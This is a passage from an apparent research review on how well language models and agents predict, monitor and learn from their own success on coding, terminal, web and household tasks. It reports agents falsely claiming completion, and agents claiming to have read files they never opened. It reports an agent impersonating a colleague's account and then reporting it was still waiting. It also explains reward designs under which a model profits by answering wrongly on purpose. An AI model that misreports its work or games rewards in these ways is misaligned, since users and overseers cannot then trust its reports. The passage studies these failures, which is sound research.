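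They compared GLM-5.2, a large model that anyone can download, with two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. The tasks came from two collections, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model attempted each task up to 32 times, so they could compare its prediction with a success rate instead of a single pass or fail. The table gives percentages, and adding the overconfidence to the success rate gives the average prediction.

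| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite: success rate | 73 | 55 | 42 |
| TBLite: overconfidence | 13 | 22 | 38 |
| TBLite: average prediction | 86 | 77 | 80 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | 62 | 32 | 22 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence | 15 | 24 | 41 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: average prediction | 77 | 56 | 63 |

Suvarna and colleagues conclude that small models are worse at anticipating their own success. But on TBLite, the average predictions of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B differ by only 6 points, while their success rates differ by 31. Most of the difference in their overconfidence comes from how often they succeed, as it does when a patient and a healthy person both predict 12 words. Tmax-9B's extra training raised its success rate on TBLite by 13 points over Qwen3.5-9B but lowered its average prediction by only 3, so it became less overconfident mainly by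 succeeding more often.

All three models lowered their predictions for the harder collection, but by slightly less than their success rates fell. They made the same kind of error as the shopper whose predictions fall as the lists get harder but always stay too high.

This doesn't mean that the models could tell one task from another within a collection. Suvarna and colleagues report no AUROC, but their Brier scores on TBLite allow a rough check. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, Tmax-9B about 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B about 0.40. A forecaster who gave every task the same probability, equal to the model's average success rate p, would have an expected Brier score of

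p × (1 − p)

This is 0.20 for GLM-5.2, 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B. Each model would have scored better if it had been given its own average success rate and predicted that for every task.

Subtracting a model's average overconfidence from each of its predictions lowers its Brier score by the square of that overconfidence, to about 0.19 for GLM-5.2, 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.26 for Qwen3.5-9B. The corrected predictions would still be hardly better than the constant forecast, or slightly worse. They might still rank the tasks usefully, since the Brier score also penalises predictions that vary too much. Without an AUROC, it is impossible to tell from these scores whether they do.

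On two tasks that the researchers chose as illustrations, the small model Qwen3.5-9B predicted its success well once and badly once. On the first task, it predicted an 18 percent chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96 percent and succeeded 29 times. On the second, both models predicted 88 percent, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times (81 percent) and Qwen3.5-9B never did. The second result is what one would expect if both models were judging the task from its description without allowing for their own abilities.

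Some of the overconfidence may also arise because the question about the models' chances didn't mention the harness, the software that passes an agent's commands to the computer and returns the results. In a comparison of four harnesses on TBLite, GLM-5.2's average score ranged from 73 to 84 percent and Qwen3.5-9B's from 25 to 43. GLM-5.2's average prediction of 86 percent would have been only about 2 points too high with the best harness, while Qwen3.5-9B's would have been about 55 points too high with the worst. Prediction error measures how accurately a model assesses its own abilities only if the question fairly describes the test conditions.

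The results may not hold for the most capable systems. Suvarna and colleagues class GLM-5.2 as a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, but it succeeded on 62 percent of the harder collection, while the best systems succeeded on 87 percent. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* gives some reason to expect these systems to predict their success better. It uses an approach from animal research, judging models by how they use information about their own confidence instead of what they report about it, and finds increasingly strong evidence of this ability in frontier models released since early 2024. However, the ability it finds is limited, and a model that uses its confidence well in such a test may still not state an accurate percentage.

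### People and models on the same questions

These error rates are hard to interpret without a human comparison. In *Quantifying uncert-AInty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested people and models on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn illustrations, and asked them for confidence estimates before and after they answered. According to Barkan and colleagues, the models' estimates were typically at least as accurate as people's, and the models were generally at least as good at telling their successes from their failures.

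Many of the models were more overconfident after answering than before. People with Alzheimer's disease usually show the opposite pattern on memory tests.

The AUROC scores in the study by Cash and colleagues were similar to those for the coding tasks, but that doesn't mean models would match human programmers at predicting their success, because AUROC depends partly on the mix of tasks. If half the tasks are trivial and half nearly impossible, almost anyone can predict which they will solve, but this is much harder when the tasks are similarly difficult. A fair comparison requires giving people and models the same tasks, and Barkan and colleagues say that recruiting people for their long coding tasks would have cost far more than it did for trivia. They also cite evidence that most people are poorly calibrated but a small fraction are quite good, so matching the average person may be a low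 standard.

Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models' predictions on multiple-choice questions with findings from human psychology. According to Barkan and colleagues' summary, the models' calibration depended less on task difficulty than people's did. The terminal tasks showed a similar pattern, with overconfidence rising by only 2 or 3 points on the harder collection.

### Predictions from a model's internal activity

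A model might contain information about its chances of success that it doesn't state in its output. To look for this information, researchers train a probe, which is a simple formula, to predict success from the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If the probe can do this when the model has read only the question, the information is available before the model answers.

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested ten models small enough to run on a single processor. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic without written reasoning. At first the models had no extra training, and the researchers asked them in words for their accuracy on a question before they answered it. These estimates were almost unrelated to how the models did, with an average correlation of 0.04. The researchers then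 adjusted the models and trained a probe on them to predict their accuracy. On topics held back from training, the correlation rose to 0.73.

The near-zero correlation doesn't conflict with the coding results, where most models did better than chance, because the models and questions were very different. Not all of the improvement is due to training, because the researchers compared a statement in words with a reading from a probe. After training, the models could no longer answer questions, so in effect a specialised copy was predicting what the original would do.

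To find out what the probe had learned, Yax and colleagues compared its predictions with two properties of the original model's answers. The model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the correct option. Its consistency was how far it concentrated on any one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H ÷ log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model assigns 97 percent probability to a wrong option and 1 percent to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88.

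On arithmetic, where the held-out questions resembled those used in training, the probe's predictions for Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medical questions about new topics, they correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The probe therefore predicted success on many questions where the model consistently chose the same wrong answer. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern on science and medicine.

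Consistency is often a good guide to accuracy, because a capable model that always gives the same answer is usually right. A prediction based on consistency can be low when a model's answers vary, but it is high when the model repeats the same wrong answer, which is when a user most needs a warning. The probe's predictions tracked consistency early in training and accuracy only later, and its ability to predict accuracy didn't extend far beyond material like its training data. The earlier models trained on trivia also lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

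In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) extended probes to agents. Their probes predict success better than several methods based on what the agents write. But the readings are taken while an agent is already working, so they are closer to a test of emergent awareness than of anticipatory awareness.

A model can't necessarily report information that a probe can find in its internal activity. Izawa and colleagues trained a probe on the internal activity of their quantized models as the models read a prompt. The probe could tell the three levels of precision apart almost perfectly from the first layer, although the models couldn't report them. When the researchers trained the models to report their own precision, the models soon answered correctly every time. But they lost this ability when the researchers quantized them by a different method, or even changed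 a setting of the same method. The models had learned which label went with each familiar pattern of activity, which didn't help them recognise a loss of precision in an unfamiliar form.

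## Language models judging their success during and after a task

An agent that has started a task has evidence it lacked beforehand, such as error messages, test results and its own half-written code. If it uses this evidence, it should get better at telling runs that will succeed from runs that will fail. Two studies of software repair tested this, and most of the models improved little or not at all.

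### An estimate after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which require changing an existing program's code to fix a reported fault. Five models were from OpenAI and five from Anthropic's Claude family, with GPT 5.1 counted twice, once with hidden reasoning and once without. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the researchers asked the model how likely it was to fix the fault with its remaining calls. After it submitted its work, they asked how likely it was to have fixed the fault. In the instructions, they told the models that they were scoring the accuracy of these estimates, not the repairs.

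All ten models were overconfident. The researchers had expected the models to estimate their own success more accurately as they became familiar with each task, but the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident.

The Sonnet models got better in the early steps at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but then became worse at it than they had been at the start. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which set those tasks apart, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Several of them improved again when they reflected on the work they had submitted. Most OpenAI models improved as they worked, but only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC after the task than after the first tool call.

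Reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse. Barkan and colleagues had also expected these models to do better, because their training might encourage them to change course when something goes wrong. These tasks were too long for a model to solve in its hidden reasoning, so this time the researchers could leave reasoning switched on.

### A separate copy as reviewer

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection where a repair changes 107 lines in four files on average. One copy of a model did the work, and a second copy, which could never run the code, estimated the first copy's chance of success. The second copy made its first estimate before the work began, when it saw the task description and could read the program's code. It made further estimates from the record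 of the run 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through, and a last one from the finished repair.

The table shows the average estimates and the actual success rates as percentages. The figures for the first estimate and the one made while looking for bugs are the success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 70 | 99 | 64 |
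| 25 percent through | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| 50 percent through | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| 75 percent through | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| After the task | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| After the task, looking for bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |
| Actual success rate | 35 | 22 | 27 |

After the task, the reviewers predicted a success rate of 73 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 61 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The actual rates were 35, 22 and 27 percent. Across all models and methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed runs were 70 percent or higher, while only 11 percent of the estimates for successful runs were below 30 percent.

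During the task, confidence fell in 71 percent of GPT's runs and 97 percent of Claude's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". The drop was a poor warning of failure, because average confidence in the successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell further in the runs that succeeded, by 46 points compared with 38. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but that figure is very imprecise because only 22 runs succeeded.

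The reviewers may have been judging how complete the work looked. A repair that is three-quarters done usually doesn't work yet, whether or not the run will eventually succeed. This would also explain why Claude's average jumped from 17 to 61 percent once the repair was finished.

Kaddour and colleagues also report that the reviewers were better at telling successes from failures before the task than after it. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures a reviewer who would otherwise think about how hard the task is. In one task, involving a dark-mode setting for a web browser, the reviewer first estimated a 45 percent chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of an option. After seeing tidy code, it raised its estimate to 82 percent,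 but the repair failed.

The evidence for a general difference is weak. The 95 percent interval for GPT is 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals overlap just as much. Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are not significant but find it suggestive that they are in the same direction for all three models. With no real difference, this would still happen about one time in eight, and more often if the models tend to misjudge the same tasks. The safer conclusion is that seeing the finished repair did not clearly help. Both before and after the task, every reviewer would have had a better Brier score if it had given its model's average success rate for every task.

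### Asking for bugs instead of confirmation

In another version of the final review, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This lowered the average estimates by 12 to 15 points. For one repair to a library catalogue, which failed, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85 percent chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the repair a 25 percent chance.

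Lower estimates are bound to be better calibrated when a model fails most of the time, even if the reviewer has found nothing wrong. Kaddour and colleagues therefore checked whether the estimates fell further for failed repairs than for successful ones. For GPT they fell by almost the same amount, 12 points for failures and 11 for successes, so the new instruction made the reviewer more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. For Gemini they fell by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and for Claude by 16 and 8. The AUROC rose to 0.57 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, but neither model's difference was statistically significant.

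The bug search more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, statistically correcting the ordinary estimates reduced the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But the correction does not improve discrimination.

### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

Claude Sonnet's confidence rose during the tasks set by Barkan and colleagues, while confidence fell for all three models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. The most obvious difference is that Barkan and colleagues had the model judge its own run as it worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a fresh copy of the model read the record of the run. They told the copy to consider whether the approach was sound and whether the agent seemed confused. Barkan and colleagues gave no such instructions, and their tasks were easier.

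The averages also cover different runs. When a model submitted its work early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to the remaining steps, so their later averages include more and more runs in which the model thought it had finished. Kaddour and colleagues' mid-task averages include only unfinished work, and their reviewers' confidence also rose once the work was done. This difference in timing may explain part of the disagreement.

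Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so they don't establish that a model rates its own work higher than a copy of it would. Kaddour and colleagues tested whether reviewers favour their own model's repairs, on 25 tasks. GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's. But Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own, so both may have given higher ratings to repairs from the model that succeeds more often.

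A third study suggests that self-assessment doesn't always raise confidence. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five models researched difficult questions on the web and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. In runs that ended with a correct answer, confidence at the last step was 15 points higher than its average over the first 70 percent of the run. In the other runs, it was 6 points lower.

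These ratings discriminated well between successes and failures only at the end, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither the ratings nor any measure calculated from the models' word probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60. The models also remained overconfident. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77 percent and their success rate was 31 percent. At the end, their average confidence was still 65 percent.

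Li and colleagues attribute the weak midway ratings to how agents search. On one set of questions, agents changed direction at least once in 87 percent of runs, and averaged 8.5 changes per run. A rating given before a change applies to a line of search that the agent then abandons. In one run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell to 55 percent just before it combined the clues and found him.

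In terminal tasks, earlier commands leave lasting changes, and the agents changed direction less often. The three models tested on these tasks gave more informative ratings midway, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78, rising to between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end.

These final scores are much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished repairs. One likely reason is that the agents in the terminal had run commands and seen the results, while the reviewing copies could only read code. The two studies also used different mixes of tasks, which affects AUROC.

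### Forecasting failure and noticing an error

An agent can notice an error and still expect to succeed. Suppose it mistypes a file name, sees the error message and corrects the command. Its chance of finishing the task has hardly changed, so if it had estimated that chance at 80 percent, it would have no reason to revise the estimate. Another agent might make no errors but lower its estimate because the program is more complicated than it looked. Catching the mistyped name resembles emergent awareness, while lowering the estimate is closer to anticipatory awareness, although both happen during the task.

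The two also need different standards of correctness. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which trains agents to state their confidence step by step, scores that confidence against the final result. In a long task several next steps may be equally good, so it is often unclear whether a particular step was correct. Confidence in single steps also doesn't translate directly into confidence in the whole task, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If a task takes 50 steps, each has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, and the agent can't repair any error, its chance of finishing correctly is

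0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

An agent that was rightly 95 percent sure of every step would still fail more than nine times in ten on a long enough task if it could not repair its errors. Real agents do better because they can repair some of them, so their success depends partly on how often they notice an error.

### Errors that agents catch unprompted

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models and then three researchers identified 1,403 errors, such as typing a city into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52 percent) without outside help. In 553 of these, the agent visibly recognised the error, by saying so or by making a targeted correction. In the other 172, it got past the error without any sign of recognising it.

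Agents therefore recognised and fixed at least 39 percent of their errors. They may have recognised more, since this figure leaves out errors they recognised but couldn't fix. They usually recognised an error about one step after making it, and the median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web.

On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46 percent of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 61 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66 percent. On the web tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 recovered from 33 percent, but the records had no screenshots, so the researchers may have missed some recoveries.

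Agents were more likely to complete a task when they recovered from their errors, but only if they recovered from all of them. They completed 60 percent of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18 percent of those in which they recovered from some, and 21 percent of those in which they recovered from none. The rate for partial recovery is low partly because only runs with at least two errors can fall in that group, and those tasks were probably harder.

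In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of these runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the error.

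They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues studied only failures, which left out the runs that agents rescued by correcting an error, so it is unsurprising that they found no effective corrections. Their figures show how agents fail but don't measure how often agents miss errors. The same applies to *AgentPerturb* (2026), which altered the information given to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and examined 30 runs that failed as a result. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong.

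### Planted errors

When a model doesn't correct an error, it may be unable to recognise it or may simply not be checking. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by placing the same wrong statement either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. He defined a model's blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

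If a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time when the user made the error but only 28 percent when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 65 percent. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89 percent, so the models could often correct these errors when prompted to look again.

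Tsui links the blind spot to training examples. The typical example in several datasets for training non-reasoning models has no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two datasets written by reasoning models has dozens. This suggests that reasoning models should catch more of their errors as they write, but Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models were no better than non-reasoning models at estimating their final success.

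Planted errors may exaggerate the problem, because the model didn't write them. Tsui also showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, and the models caught only 4 to 11 percent. So the models may not have recognized most of their real errors, even when the errors seemed to be a user's. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that, in a similar test, models sometimes noticed and repaired planted errors in their reasoning without being prompted, but commonly missed simple ones.

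A model can correct an error without detecting it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected 10 percent of its errors but corrected 29 percent. It could correct an undetected error by solving the problem again and getting a different answer. Similarly, some of the agents in Duan and colleagues' records got past an error without seeming to recognise it.

### What agents report when they stop

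Most users never see an agent's estimate after each step. They only see it stop and say that it has finished. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) measured how reliable that statement is on websites altered to make tasks harder. Four of six agents that read pages as text declared completion in at least 99 percent of runs, and between 54 and 85 percent of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in about 65 percent of runs, but more than half of those had also failed.

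GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models, did better on robot tasks. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlled a robot by writing code, then used camera images and other sensor readings to report whether they had succeeded. Astra correctly reported failure in 70 percent of its failed attempts and wrongly claimed success in 15 percent. Two systems built on Claude Opus correctly reported failure in 37 and 29 percent of theirs and wrongly claimed success in 34 and 27 percent. The remaining failed attempts ended without a report, for example because the agent had used up its budget. Astra's percentages are based on only 20 failures in 75 attempts.

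An agent's report can also be wrong about what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files and report what they had covered. All the files would have fitted in the models' context windows at once. The researchers checked the tool-call records to see which files each agent had opened, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file.

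Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. In 53 percent of these incomplete reviews, they claimed to have read everything, and in another 28 percent they didn't mention the missed files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

These false reports may come from poor self-monitoring, if the agent lost track of which files it had opened, or from training, if it learned that reporting complete work earns a better score. Smyth and colleagues deliberately make no judgement about intent. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the agent to list the files it has not opened before it writes its report. If the list is right and the report still claims a complete review, the agent had the information and left it out.

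## Whether language models learn from a wrong prediction

A language model can learn from a failure in two ways. While the failure is still recorded in the conversation, the model can take it into account in its next prediction. The model itself doesn't change, so the lesson is lost when the conversation ends, much as a patient with mnemonic anosognosia loses what he learned from a test. Developers can also train the model on its failures, which changes its weights and so affects its predictions in every later conversation.

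### Nine job offers

Barkan and colleagues tested the first kind of learning by having models play a software contractor. A model received nine offers in a row, each to write a short Python function. For each offer, it stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the function and earned one dollar if the code passed every test, or lost one dollar if it didn't. The model could still see earlier offers, decisions, code and results, and the researchers instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

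The researchers drew the offers from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that none had solved. They used each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks once, so exactly half the offers were solvable. A model that accepted or declined every offer would break even on average. A perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per offer.

All the models were still overconfident at the ninth offer, with average predictions above 50 percent. They could have been learning from their results and still been overconfident, because eight results are not many. A forecaster that starts at 80 percent and gives that belief as much weight as eight results should still predict 65 percent after four successes and four failures. But GPT 4.1's average prediction hardly moved, while Claude Sonnet 3.5's fell somewhat.

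GPT 4.1's profit also stayed close to zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 earned much more on the ninth offer than on the first, mainly because they declined more offers. Their AUROC rose only slightly or not at all. By the fifth offer, Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time.

Declining more offers can raise profit even if a model gets no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model ranks 100 tasks, 50 of them solvable, from most to least promising. If it accepts the top 90, including 48 solvable ones, it gains 48 dollars and loses 42, for a profit of 6. If it keeps the same ranking but accepts only the top 50, including 33 solvable ones, it gains 33 dollars and loses 17, for a profit of 16.

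Barkan and colleagues found that each model mostly accepted offers when its stated confidence was above some threshold. For a contractor who cares only about average profit, that threshold should be 50 percent. The models were risk-averse and had higher thresholds, which partly made up for their overconfidence. This also meant that a small drop in stated confidence could push many offers below the threshold.

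A model saw results only for the jobs it accepted, so it could not find out when it had turned down a good one. More capable models tended to learn more from their results, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 4, which did worse than every Sonnet model. In several smaller models, discrimination got worse. The researchers had again switched off hidden reasoning, and a model that could think about its record before answering might learn more from it.

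### Rewarding an accurate probability

Developers can use reinforcement learning to make a lasting change to a model. The model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Usually a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than admitting ignorance. They cite studies in which models became more overconfident after such training.

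Developers can instead have the model state its confidence and reward it for accuracy. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, by Ashutosh Hathidara, uses this reward:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The subtracted part is the squared error from the Brier score. Suppose the true chance of success is p. The model earns 1 − (1 − c)² if it succeeds and 1 − c² if it fails, so its expected reward is

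p × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on the model's stated probability, c. It is zero when c equals p and reduces the expected reward otherwise, so stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward. If the true probability is 0.3, the expected reward is 0.79 for stating 0.3, 0.70 for stating 0, and 0.43 for stating 0.9.

This result depends on the squaring. If the reward were 1 minus the absolute difference between c and Y, the same model's expected reward would be 0.58 for stating 0.3 and 0.70 for stating 0. It would maximize its expected reward by stating 0 whenever the chance was below one half.

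### When failing on purpose pays

This reward creates a different problem if the model earns nothing else. A model that always states its true chance expects to earn 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 for an answer with an even chance of being right and 1 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. It can therefore earn more by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence than by trying. Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding a point for a correct answer:

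reward = Y − (c − Y)²

The expected reward for an accurately stated chance is now p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. This fix doesn't work with every scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors without limit, an answer with an even chance of being right averages about −0.19 even with the extra point, which is less than the 0 for an answer certain to be wrong.

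Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which rewards avoid this problem in general in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They also trained models on ordinary question sets, using both sound rewards, which avoid the problem, and flawed ones, which don't. Under some of the flawed rewards, models learned to answer certain questions wrongly with low confidence, while the sound rewards resisted this. Some sound rewards also penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, which would suit a user who loses more from a failed job than from doing an easy one by hand.

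Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model answered a question, analysed what might be wrong with its answer and then stated its confidence, which was therefore a post-task estimate, not a prediction. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, a version trained only for correctness had an expected calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A version trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, with almost the same accuracy (62.1 percent, compared with 63.0). On mathematics, the combined reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

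Asking the ordinary version to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The improvement carried over only partly to new material. On six other sets of questions, the version trained with this reward had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the version trained only for correctness and 0.40 for the model before either kind of training. Yax and colleagues found a similar limit in their trained probes.

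### Training an agent on how the task ends

Hathidara asked an agent at every step how confident it was that the whole task would succeed, and scored each answer against the final outcome. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, and it worked in three simulated settings: household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop).

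In the first experiments, the model trained on recordings of its earlier runs. The table shows how well different measures separated steps in successful runs from steps in failed ones.

| AUROC | Household tasks | Text games | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step count and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
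| Confidence before training, adjusted for step count and length | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.509 |
| Confidence after training, adjusted for step count and length | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Training improved discrimination in all three settings. But in two of them, a simple formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output did better than the trained confidence. Successful and failed runs differ in length. If failed runs last longer, a late step probably belongs to a failure, and an agent can get a high AUROC by lowering its confidence with each step.

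The last two rows of the table show what remains of the models' confidence after removing the part predictable from step count and length. The untrained model's remaining confidence was close to guessing, while the trained model's was still somewhat informative. Training therefore did more than teach the model to count steps. The shop result is the least certain because those recordings contained only about 20 successful steps.

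The untrained model's next-word probabilities also contained useful information that did not appear in the text it produced. Hathidara measured the entropy of these probabilities. Low entropy predicted success on household tasks with an AUROC of 0.741, better than the trained model's stated confidence.

The choice of confidence reward made little difference to discrimination. In the shop, six ways of scoring confidence gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, with overlapping margins of error, while training without a confidence reward gave 0.559. One of the six was the plain-distance reward, which encourages a model to state a confidence of 0 or 1. It can still do well because AUROC depends only on how the stated confidences rank the steps.

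### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent can seem to foresee its failures just by recognising hard tasks. Suppose it attempts two tasks six times each, succeeding five times at the first and once at the second. If it estimates its chance of success at 0.8 throughout every attempt at the first task and 0.2 throughout every attempt at the second, its overall AUROC is 0.83. Its AUROC within each task is only 0.5, because the estimates don't distinguish the attempts that succeed from those that fail. A user could rely on these estimates to choose a task but not to decide when to stop a run that is going badly.

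Hathidara separated these abilities in a second set of experiments, in which the agent trained on six new attempts of its own at each household task. The agent earned reward for success, so it did not benefit from failing on purpose. Four versions of the agent also earned reward for accurate confidence, each under a slightly different formula. A control version earned reward for success and for writing its confidence in the right format.

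Over the first three steps, where step count predicts almost nothing, the AUROC rose from 0.689 before training to between 0.737 and 0.790 in the four versions, compared with 0.708 in the control. The agent succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts both before and after training.

The expected calibration error over all steps improved much more, from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rare success was, which does not improve discrimination. Only 5.7 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent.

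Training brought no detectable improvement within tasks. The AUROC over the first three steps was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 after it. Hathidara chose this measure in advance as the main test, and none of the four versions passed. The test was weak, though, because it counted only tasks with both successes and failures, and each comparison had 7 to 13 such tasks.

The improvement came mainly from ranking tasks earlier. Before training, the agent's confidence at the first step was almost uninformative, with an AUROC of 0.562. In a separate check where the untrained agent always chose its most probable output, it stated a confidence of exactly 50 percent at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, the first-step AUROC rose to between 0.642 and 0.700, although the agent had not yet seen the result of any action. By the third step, however, even the untrained agent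 ranked tasks well. The success rate on the more promising half of the tasks at that point was 36 percent before training and 35 or 36 percent after it.

The training method may explain this. It compares the attempts in each group of six and favours those that earned more reward than the group's average. When all six fail, the attempts with lower confidence earn more, so training lowers the agent's confidence at every step of such tasks, including the first. The agent gets no example from these groups of how a failing attempt differs from a successful one.

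The text games are a possible exception. Among tasks with mixed results, within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three. But the average over all the mixed tasks in each version was 0.476 before training and 0.506 after, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the control reached 0.517. Hathidara could not establish that the confidence reward caused the gain.

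### Larger models and learning when to stop

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Hathidara repeated the household experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, and its AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729. The 95 percent interval for the change is −0.016 to 0.073, so there may have been no improvement. Too few tasks had mixed results to measure discrimination within tasks.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* covers five models with up to 32 billion parameters and leaves them unchanged. It trains a probe to predict whether an answer is right from the model's internal activity after answering. It then trains a second predictor to match the probe's predictions using only the activity from before the answer. The second predictor recovers much of the calibration that a model normally gains by answering. A user could consult it before handing over a question, but the model's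 own statements about its chances of answering correctly would be no more accurate.

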